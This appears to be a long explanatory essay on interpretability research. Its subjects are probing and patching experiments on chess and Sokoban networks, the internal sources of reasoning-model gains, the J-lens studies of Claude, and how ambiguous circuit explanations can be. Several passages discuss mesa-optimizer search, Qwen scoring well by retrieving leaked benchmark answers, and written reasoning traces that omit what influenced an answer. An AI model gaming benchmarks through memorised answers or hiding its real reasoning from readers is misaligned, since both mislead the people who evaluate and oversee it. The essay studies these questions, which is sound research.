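The probe found the destination of the third move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the random network. The comparison is needed because a flexible probe might compute the move from the board on its own. A positive result shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it, since it could be a by-product of another calculation.

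Ablation tests for use. The experimenter sets a component's contribution to zero, lets the network finish and sees what changes. 

Jenner and colleagues found one attention head that often copies information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. When they set the number that controls how much it copies along that route to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. (The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.) Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

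If ablating a component changes the output, the output depends on that component. The change doesn't show what the component computes, and a network with a part missing may behave unlike the intact one. If the output doesn't change, another part may be doing the same job, as in the earlier example of the system with parts A and B.

Activation patching replaces a component's activations instead of deleting them:

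1. Take a puzzle and make a second board that differs in one detail, such as a missing pawn, so that the winning move no longer works.
2. Run the network on the altered board and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original board, but overwrite the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the run finish, and record how far the probability of the correct move falls.
5. Repeat for every square and layer.

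The researchers chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weak network, so that obvious features of the board were less likely to explain the result. In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

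Patching shows that the output depends on information at a location, but not what that information is. A shortcut that recognises squares from which a rook could attack the king would also make h4 important.

A further ablation makes that shortcut less plausible. Some of Leela's heads copy information along the paths of a particular piece, for example between squares a rook's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the team blocked these rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination square. They did the same for other pieces, using the matching heads. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking heads that didn't match the moving piece had little effect. Leela therefore seems to compute what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet.

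In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues described a stricter kind of patching called an interchange intervention. The experimenter writes down a complete algorithm, then tests whether certain activations act as one of its variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result and then adds the third. The experimenter runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activations that supposedly hold the sum 9 into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 6 to 12.

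The accuracy score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A score near 100% shows that the activations behave like the variable on the inputs tested, although a different algorithm may pass the same test. Irrelevant activations can also score high. If the network only outputs whether the total exceeds 10, and 80% of the swaps shouldn't change that output, copying irrelevant activations will score 80%. The method also needs an explicit algorithm to test, and Jenner and his colleagues say they have no precise description of how Leela looks ahead.

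### Joining features into a graph

These methods work best when a researcher already knows where to look. Individual activations are often hard to label, because a network can use the same ones for several unrelated things. Sparse features are an attempt to separate these uses. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied them to a newer Leela network:

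1. Train a substitute for each part of the network that reproduces its output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Label a feature by looking at the squares where it is most active, and check the label against a rule.
3. For one position and one move, cancel each active feature in turn, and keep those that change the move's probability most.
4. Cancel each of these again and measure the effect on later features. Draw an arrow for each effect.
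5. Remove the weakest features and arrows.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence one another and the output. Anthropic based its account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 on graphs of this type.

Researchers can check the labels against the rules of chess. One feature supposedly marks an opposing piece that a pawn can capture. The rule held for 97.0% of the feature's sampled activations, and the feature was active in 86.6% of the cases that fitted the rule. Another feature supposedly marks the square from which the chosen move starts. The rule held for 88.0% of its activations, but the label is much too broad, because the feature was active in only 1.7% of the cases that fitted the rule.

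In the main case study, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. The graph includes features for the bishop that supports the queen and for the squares that an opposing rook defends. The researchers trace the mistake to features that put too much weight on defensive duties around one of the pawns.

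Such a graph, together with the interventions behind it, is evidence of which intermediate results contributed to a move in a particular position. The network may work differently in other positions. The substitutes only approximate the original network, and removing the weaker arrows may discard many small influences that matter in combination.

### How much the chess results establish

In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and his colleagues kept, the opponent's reply landed on the square to which the first piece had just moved, usually to capture it, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles. The study is therefore evidence of look-ahead in certain sharp positions, not in Leela's play as a whole. It also followed only one line of play in each puzzle.

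*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to later moves and to pairs of lines. Probes could recover information about the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh. In 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good, patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other. We would expect this if Leela evaluated both lines, but it doesn't show that a separate step compares them. The move probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that makes one move look worse raises the probabilities of the others.

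Some of the other results look more like pattern matching. The head that copies information back from the third move matters a lot when the opponent captures on the square of the first move, and much less in other kinds of puzzle. It also responds more strongly when checkmate is near. But it appears to respond to the same patterns at moves one to three and three to five, which suggests a mechanism that Leela reuses at different depths. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests tests on chess with slightly different rules, which would help because patterns specific to ordinary chess should fail where the new rules change the consequences of a move.

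Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move and the final output didn't. These failures still showed signs of look-ahead. A probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. In 97.0% of the failures, the network's separate estimate of who will win was also better after the right move than after the move Leela chose.

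Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, but Leela usually chose a quiet move. The researchers suspected that late layers favour safe play, so they shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In a general set of puzzles, the same shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Attacking moves tend to solve puzzles, so some of the recovery may have come from a general bias towards such moves rather than from restoring a solution the network had already found.

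To explain a performance gain from internal evidence, an investigator has to examine both the older and the newer network. Suppose the newer network solves more puzzles, and the investigator finds look-ahead in it. The older network may have the same look-ahead, and training may only have weakened a preference for safe moves that used to override it. In that case, training elicited an existing procedure rather than teaching a new one. If the networks do differ in look-ahead, the investigator still has to check that this accounts for the difference in output.

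### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have come closer to describing a full mechanism in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The main network in these studies has about 1.3 million weights. It is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps a memory between moves. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

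The network solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move. Planning could explain this, but so might complex learned shortcuts, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts.

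Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way a box would next leave it and from which direction the player would next enter it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes grew more accurate while the network waited.

To test whether the routes guided behaviour, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' patterns to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when the patterns came from random probes. For routes that a box had to travel, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the effect on box routes was much weaker, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

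Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on harder levels. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future, and how often the behaviour changed to match when they edited the activations to change the probe's prediction. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Behaviour followed the edit |
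|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well but had almost no influence, so someone who relied on prediction alone could have mistaken it for part of the mechanism. A failed edit is also weak evidence, because the experimenter may have edited the wrong activations.

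The team found that the network uses a plan, but concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, or several plans held at once. Bush and colleagues had seen the network abandon routes that turned out to be blocked, but their evidence that it evaluates plans consists of examples.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the board. The team found routes in 59 of them. For instance, a channel for "right" is active on squares from which a box or the player will move right.

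The weights between these channels build the plan. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another can replace it. When two routes lead in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more route channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, and the share still fell by 41.3%. When they removed the weights through which two routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Strengthening the weights that extend routes let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a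 40 × 40 level. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks trained from different starting weights. Because this explanation concerns the weights, it should apply across boards, whereas an attribution graph describes one input.

The researchers conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer. The network does hold competing routes and select among them, which answers much of the doubt in the 2024 study. It is less clear that it has an objective for scoring them. The activation that marks a route also serves as its score, and it ignores the route's length, although training penalized every step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer one. Calling this search seems reasonable to me, but the network's way of scoring routes is crude, and the researchers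 couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

### Why games were easier to study

All of these experiments needed access to the networks' weights, which are public for the chess and Sokoban networks. With that access, the work can take little compute. Cruz ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card in about two days.

The games also had known correct answers. Researchers knew the best continuation of each chess puzzle, so they could label the third move and check whether it still worked on an altered board. In both games, the networks keep much of their information about a square in the activations for that square, so the researchers knew where to look. Steps in a mathematical proof don't correspond to squares on a board, so researchers would not have the same guide to which activations to examine.

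The researchers' precise prediction helped most. They expected the destination of the third move to affect the choice of the first, and the experiment could have shown otherwise. A claim such as "the model reasons" is much harder to test. Even so, success in games may not carry over to other tasks, and Jenner and his colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

### If the network has no separate search module

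A hand-written search program usually has separate routines for proposing plans, scoring them and choosing one, but nothing in training particularly favours keeping these jobs separate. The definition used by Hubinger and his colleagues allows for this, since by "mesa-optimizer" they mean a network that carries out a search, not a smaller agent within it. In Sokoban, the same activations encode both a route and its strength, which may partly explain why the 2024 team failed to find a value for each plan. An investigator who looks only for a distinct module could therefore miss a search that the network does carry out.

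If a test doesn't require a network to have a search module, almost any network that prefers good moves to bad ones could count as searching. The test can avoid this by checking whether quantities inside the network are related in the ways a search must produce, wherever the network stores them.

| Intervention | If the network searches | If it uses shortcuts tied to the current board |
|---|---|---|
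| Change what follows from one candidate, but not the current board | It becomes more or less likely to choose that candidate | Little change |
| Exchange the scores of two candidates | The choice switches | No separate scores to exchange |
| Allow more computation | Plans get longer or better, mostly on hard problems | Little benefit after the shortcuts have run |
| Change the goal but keep the rules | It finds plans for the new goal, if it can represent that goal | It keeps making moves that suited the old one |

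Interchange interventions suit the first two tests because they let an experimenter copy a pattern spread over many activations rather than a single component. Patching the third move in chess resembles the first test, and the waiting steps in Sokoban resemble the third. The 40 × 40 level tests something else, because it enlarges the board but keeps the same goal. A network may also meet one condition and not another. For example, the Sokoban network chooses among routes without scoring their length, so it is more informative to ask which parts of a search it carries out than whether it searches.

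## Internal evidence on why reasoning models do better

Researchers studying an open reasoning model lack the board that guided the chess and Sokoban teams, but they can often compare the model with its version from before reasoning training. Because the two versions share an architecture and the newer one was trained from the older one's weights, researchers can transfer activation patterns, or even single words, from one to the other and measure how much of the performance gain transfers too.

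Four of the rival explanations concern the network itself, and each leads to a different expectation about its internals. (Leaked test answers count as retrieval here.)

| Explanation of the gain | What one should find inside | Measurement | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly learned procedure | The newer model computes intermediate results that the older one doesn't, and loses the gain without them | Look for features that only the newer model has, then remove them | Weights of both models |
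| Elicitation | The older model can already carry out the steps and needs a push at the right moments | Add patterns to the older model's activations and see how much of the gain appears | Weights of both models |
| Retrieval | The answer depends on activations tied to one stored problem, with no such effect on new problems | Copy activations between models, on leaked and on new problems | Weights, and a good idea of which problems leaked |
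| Extra computation | Both models do the same work per token, and the newer one uses more tokens | Give both the same number of tokens and compare their intermediate results | Weights of both models |

A customer who can limit the length of a product's reasoning can run a rough version of the last test, without the intermediate results, but can't run the other three. The first two explanations are hard to separate even with access to the weights, because an older model may seem to lack an ability only because nobody has found how to elicit it.

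### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for that push. They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, four by distillation on a stronger model's written reasoning, and one, QwQ-32B, by both.

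They first needed a list of the kinds of step a reasoning model takes, and they didn't want to decide in advance what would be on it:

1. Let the reasoning model solve problems, and average its activations over each sentence it writes.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This is a small network that has to rebuild each average from a few features, chosen from a very short list (5 to 15 in the versions they used).
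3. Give another language model the sentences that activate a feature most strongly, and ask it what those sentences do. Typical answers would be checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.

Sparse autoencoders can learn different features on each training run. For one model, the team trained five autoencoders with different random seeds, and on average 93.3% of the features in one matched a feature in another. People also labelled that model's 15 categories, and their labels agreed with the language model's on 14 of them.

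Next, the researchers ran the reasoning model's texts through the base model and noted every place where the base model would have predicted a different next token. For each category of step, they searched for a pattern that, when added to the base model's activations at those places, made the reasoning model's token more likely.

The finished hybrid runs both models side by side. If both rank the same next token highest, the hybrid outputs that token. Otherwise, the software uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and adds the matching pattern to the base model, which then generates the token. The table shows the three pairs that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

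| Training of the reasoning model | Test | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
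| Both | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29.1% |
| Both | MATH500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Averaged over three tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled models. In the first group, the software usually steered only 5–12% of the tokens.

The controls show that both the content of the patterns and their timing matter. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and MATH500. Adding the pattern for a randomly chosen category recovered only 20–28%, and random patterns of the same strength made the base model worse. When the researchers steered at random places in the text, the smaller model lost accuracy and the larger one recovered 28% of the gain.

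This is good evidence for elicitation. Fifteen patterns can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have done most of the algebra itself. The difference between the two kinds of training also matters, because recovering 76% from every pair would be weak evidence about any of them. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean their method missed the right patterns.

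The hybrids recovered less than 76% of the gain on harder problems. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, they recovered 49–60% on the two tests of competition mathematics. On MATH500, the steered 32-billion-weight model scored 14 points below the reasoning model. That gap might reflect a new procedure or imperfect steering.

Some of the recovered gain could also come from better presentation rather than better reasoning. Wu and colleagues found with Qwen that the prompt format alone can change a base model's score considerably. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model and the hybrid identical prompts, but the added patterns might still correct the base model's poor handling of the format.

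The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model throughout. The base model never determines when to check a result, and whether the ability to time these checks counts as elicitation or as a new skill depends partly on how those terms are defined.

### How much a few borrowed words carry

The reasoning model in the hybrid intervenes at only a few places. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much such sparse intervention helps, but by borrowing whole tokens instead of steering activations. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a version they had trained with GRPO, and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

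| What the researchers did to the base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% |
| Made it begin with "Alright", as the trained model does | 13.23% |
| Began with "Alright", then used the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Used the trained model's favourite token wherever the two disagreed | 18.44% |
| For comparison: the trained model alone | 19.32% |

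The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, so a typical response of 6,217 tokens contained around 250 borrowed ones. These were enough to recover 90.5% of the gain, though the margin of error is wide (77% to 109%). Each borrowed token stays in the text and the base model continues from it, so an early one can change the rest of the response.

This result makes the steering experiment harder to interpret. That experiment used the patterns that made the trained model's token more likely where the models disagreed, so part of the 76% may come from supplying the right token rather than from triggering a behaviour such as checking. However, a pattern shared by thousands of sentences carries much less information than a free choice of token, and the random-category control suggests that the categories are meaningful. It would still help to know how often the hybrid wrote the trained model's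 token, and how it would score if it just borrowed the token in those cases.

Extra computation may also contribute. Borrowing tokens nearly doubled the length of the base model's responses, from 3,248 tokens to almost the trained model's 6,504. Length alone probably isn't enough, because inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest form of elicitation, in which training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. They used a sampling method that aims to raise the probability of each complete response to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, this raised the 4-billion-weight base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the trained model's 84.4%. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. But the method worked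 poorly for long responses, many of which ended without an answer, so a better sampler might improve scores more.

### Comparing the weights and features of two models

Other researchers have compared the two models' weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studies a rank-1 part of the change, which replaces the full table of changes with one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, 8,000 numbers replace 16 million. The paper reports that this part recovers reasoning ability that would otherwise require full training, by adjusting a few critical tokens. The base model also did significantly better when given the opening tokens of a response from the rank-1 model. Venhoff and his co-authors cite related work by Ward and colleagues, in which small rank-1 additions to a model recovered 73–90% of reasoning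 performance.

A small change in the weights is consistent with elicitation, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. For example, changing one character in a program can make a broken sorting routine work.

A more direct way to look for something new is to compare features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a sparse crosscoder, which learns a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of both the base model and the trained one. A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations is shared, while one that helps only with the trained model's is a candidate for a new ability. The paper applies this method to models trained by reinforcement learning and to fine-tuned ones.

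Venhoff and colleagues object that such a comparison could miss the important difference between the models. If training mainly taught a model when to use its abilities, both models might have all the same features and differ only in the order in which those features become active. A crosscoder that found no new features would therefore show that the models share the same features, but not that they combine them in the same way.

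A university group could run most of these experiments. The models are open, and both Venhoff's and Zhang's teams have published their code. Borrowing tokens took less than eight hours on one graphics processor for each year's AIME problems. Outsiders cannot run any of these experiments on a commercial reasoning model.

### What random rewards change inside Qwen

The retrieval explanation makes its clearest prediction about a model's internals when researchers know which problems have leaked into the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is such a case, since it could recite many MATH-500 problems and also improved when its rewards were random or wrong. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* compares the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues trained on uninformative rewards.

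The researchers first measured perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text is under a model. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. As training with wrong rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, problem included. It was predicting these answers better even as it got worse at predicting text in general. Both perplexities rose for Llama and OLMo, which show no sign of having memorised the problems. On LiveMathBench, whose problems hadn't leaked, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

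They then copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. Copying MLP activations restored much more of the trained model's accuracy than copying attention-head activations. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, copying restored almost no accuracy at any layer. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower performance on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening certain inputs to the MLPs, and they report that general reasoning stayed intact.

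Together with the recitation tests, this makes it likely that retrieval accounts for part of Qwen's gain. It is less certain that the retrieval happens in layers 18 to 20. Copying earlier layers also worked well, and the researchers picked out these layers mainly because they come just before the collapse, where a second measure also begins to change. Even good evidence of location can mislead. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers can sometimes change what a model knows by editing a part other than the one where the knowledge seemed to be.

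The choice of examples is a bigger problem. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That group would also include questions the model now solved by writing Python code, or had previously been marked wrong on because of the answer's format. The researchers did find that the model became better at completing the MATH-500 questions in this group from a partial prompt, but not those from LiveMathBench. Still, selecting questions by whether the model could recite them before training would have been a fairer test, because the selection wouldn't depend on the gain that needs explaining.

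The score rose slightly even on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so the researchers attribute this gain to better formatting or to abilities the model already had. Retrieval and elicitation can therefore contribute to different parts of the same model's improvement.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* gives an account in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probabilities. This account of training is compatible with the earlier account of how the finished model answers. If training strengthens whatever a model already favours, it may strengthen a stored answer on a leaked problem.

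The leak may extend to newer models, since Qwen3-8B completed partial problems as Qwen2.5-Math did. This could affect the token-borrowing experiment, which used a smaller Qwen3 model and AIME problems going back to 2022. Zhang and her co-authors removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the reinforcement learning data, but they had no control over Qwen's pretraining. A few borrowed words might help a model either recall a solution or work one out.

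### Unwritten steps in Claude

Only the companies that make commercial models can examine them in this way, and Anthropic has published the most about its own. In 2025, its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active between "Dallas" and "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is evidence that the model identified the state first, rather than recalling "Dallas" and "Austin" together as a single fact. The researchers also found that before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had features active for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

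Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran similar tests on newer Claude models with a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They made tiny changes to the activations at one layer, in the mathematical sense of taking a derivative, and calculated the effect on the network's final activations at the same token and at later ones. The average effect over a thousand texts is

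J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, h_final for those at the last layer, and E for the average. Multiplying a given set of activations by J, and then applying the model's usual output stage, produces a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model write, now or later. Averaging matters because it picks out concepts the model could put into words in many contexts, including ones it isn't about to write.

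One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

| Intervention | How often the expected new answer came first |
|---|---|
| Exchange the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | 54% in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5 |
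| Exchange only the part of a concept that lies in the J-space (90 questions) | 61% |
| Exchange only the rest of the concept | 28% |
| The same, while holding the J-space part fixed | 6% |
| Exchange one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question | 40%, or 53% at double strength |

The model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number. Swapping the animals had to happen earlier in the network than swapping the answers, typically by about 17% of its depth. If the "spider" pattern already contained the answer, 8, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

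Rhymes gave a similar result. After a first line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned rhyme was already influencing the model's output before the end of the line.

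The result most relevant to reasoning models comes from removing the J-space's most active patterns, which lowered GSM8K scores much more when the model had to answer at once than when it could write out its working. The researchers suggest that writing lets the model write down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This fits the view that a trace carries intermediate results, but the extra computation that comes with a longer output could also explain it. Repeating the intervention with dots in place of the working would help to rule that out.

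Explaining a gain also requires a comparison with an earlier model, and the paper compares a Claude model with its base. The base model already had a J-space, and post-training changed some of its contents. For instance, when a user mentions a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the post-trained model has words such as "unsafe" active while it is still processing the message, and the base model doesn't. The comparison doesn't cover mathematical ability. Anthropic could extend it to two-step questions that only the post-trained model answers correctly. If the correct middle step also appears in the base model, training probably improved the use of a step the base model could already take. If it never appears there, that would be some evidence that training added the step.

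Outsiders can repeat the method on open models, though not on Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, as he describes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He found that as few as ten short texts give a usable J-lens. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read. He is not convinced by every detail about how that space is organised, and some of those details may not hold in other models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a smaller example on an open model.

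The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and exchanging numbers worked poorly, which limits its use for studying mathematics. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lens favours directions in which a small disturbance grows strongly and coherently as it passes through the network. It may therefore miss a result that the network computes, uses once and drops. If so, the absence of an intermediate step from the list is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

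### Models that reason without writing

Some experimental models are designed to do more of their reasoning in activations. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, feeds the network's last activations straight back as the next input instead of choosing a token at the end of a pass. A recurrent-depth model runs the same group of layers several times before it produces each token. Both designs let the network take more steps in sequence without producing text.

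This lets the network pass more information from one step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a list of 4,000 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits. The network probably uses only a fraction of that capacity, but it no longer has to reduce its work to a single token after every pass.

Researchers have had some success probing these hidden steps. Coconut's developers made their model return to words after a hidden step and found that its next-token probabilities were sometimes spread over several possible next steps in the problem. They compared this to a search that keeps several branches open, but spread-out probabilities can also mean that the model is unsure. The Sokoban studies provide stronger evidence of search because editing the planned routes changed the player's moves.

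Results from ordinary models also suggest that unwritten steps are readable. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and copying activations between runs confirmed that those depths mattered. Brauer and her colleagues likewise recovered most of the intermediate values at rows of dots. But in all these cases the researchers knew which values to look for, and in a long proof they wouldn't. A list of active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", also doesn't show how the model connects them.

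Written traces make such guesses easy to form, so researchers would lose a useful source of hypotheses if commercial models stopped writing them. They would lose less evidence than it seems, since traces often leave out what influenced the answer. Outsiders would lose more, because experiments with hints and edited reasoning need text to read or change. They would have only the answer, the price and the response time.

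Hidden reasoning makes it easier to test whether extra computation explains why reasoning models do better, because a model can compute more without writing more words. With a recurrent-depth model, an experimenter can run the same layers eight times instead of four on the same question, and any improvement must come from the additional passes.

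## Why internal evidence may still leave several explanations standing

Researchers who have a network's weights, choose the right inputs and run careful interventions can still end up with several explanations that pass every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a given behaviour, and researchers often announce that they have found "the circuit" for a task, as if their explanation were identifiable.

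In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests pick out one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to go through the candidates one by one.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and turns the sum into one activation. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some and remove the rest.

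Researchers who look for mechanisms usually work in one of two directions, and the team tried both. Starting from the circuit goes like this:

1. Remove some neurons and connections, and run what is left as if it were a complete network.
2. Keep it as a perfect circuit if its output matches the full network's on every test input.
3. For each neuron in the circuit, list the logic gates (such as "and" or "or") that fit its activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons before it.

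A researcher can instead start with the algorithm, writing down a formula for exclusive-or and then looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A set of neurons passes if copying its activations from one run into another (an interchange intervention) always produces the output the formula predicts.

Starting from the circuit, the team found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in all. Starting from the algorithm, they tried only two formulas and found 159 locations that passed, including some for each formula. They consider most of these explanations incompatible because the explanations involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

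A second exclusive-or network helps explain why the numbers are so large. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. In one of the circuits, a certain neuron's activation is below −0.003 when both inputs are 1, above 0.321 when both are 0, and in between when only one is 1. The method allows each neuron just two values, so the interpreter has to choose a threshold. A threshold of −0.003 makes the neuron a detector of "not both", and a threshold of 0.321 makes it a detector of "neither". Half of that circuit's 24 interpretations use one threshold and half use the other. An interpreter who could assign three values would say that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, which covers both readings. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the method's limit of two values per neuron.

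Starting from the algorithm left fewer candidates in this second network, where only four of 56 formulas passed, at 12 locations in total. Two of the four are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". These are the same calculation, with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate values. The other two are related in the same way, but needlessly check "A or B" a second time. None of the four uses "A and not B" as an intermediate value, as one of the exclusive-or circuits discussed earlier does. On this test, looking inside seems to have distinguished two mechanisms that no query could tell apart. It didn't settle the location, since either of two neurons could hold "A or B".

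So the raw counts overstate the number of different explanations that remain, but there is still more than one. The team also repeated the experiment on many networks that varied in size and training.

| Change | Explanations found from the circuit | Explanations found from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Five neurons per hidden layer instead of two | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
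| Training on up to four logic gates at once instead of one | Fewer | Fewer |
| Adding random noise to the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Training until the error is very small | No significant change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

Among the networks of different sizes for which the methods found any explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit-first results undercount the explanations, because the team skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

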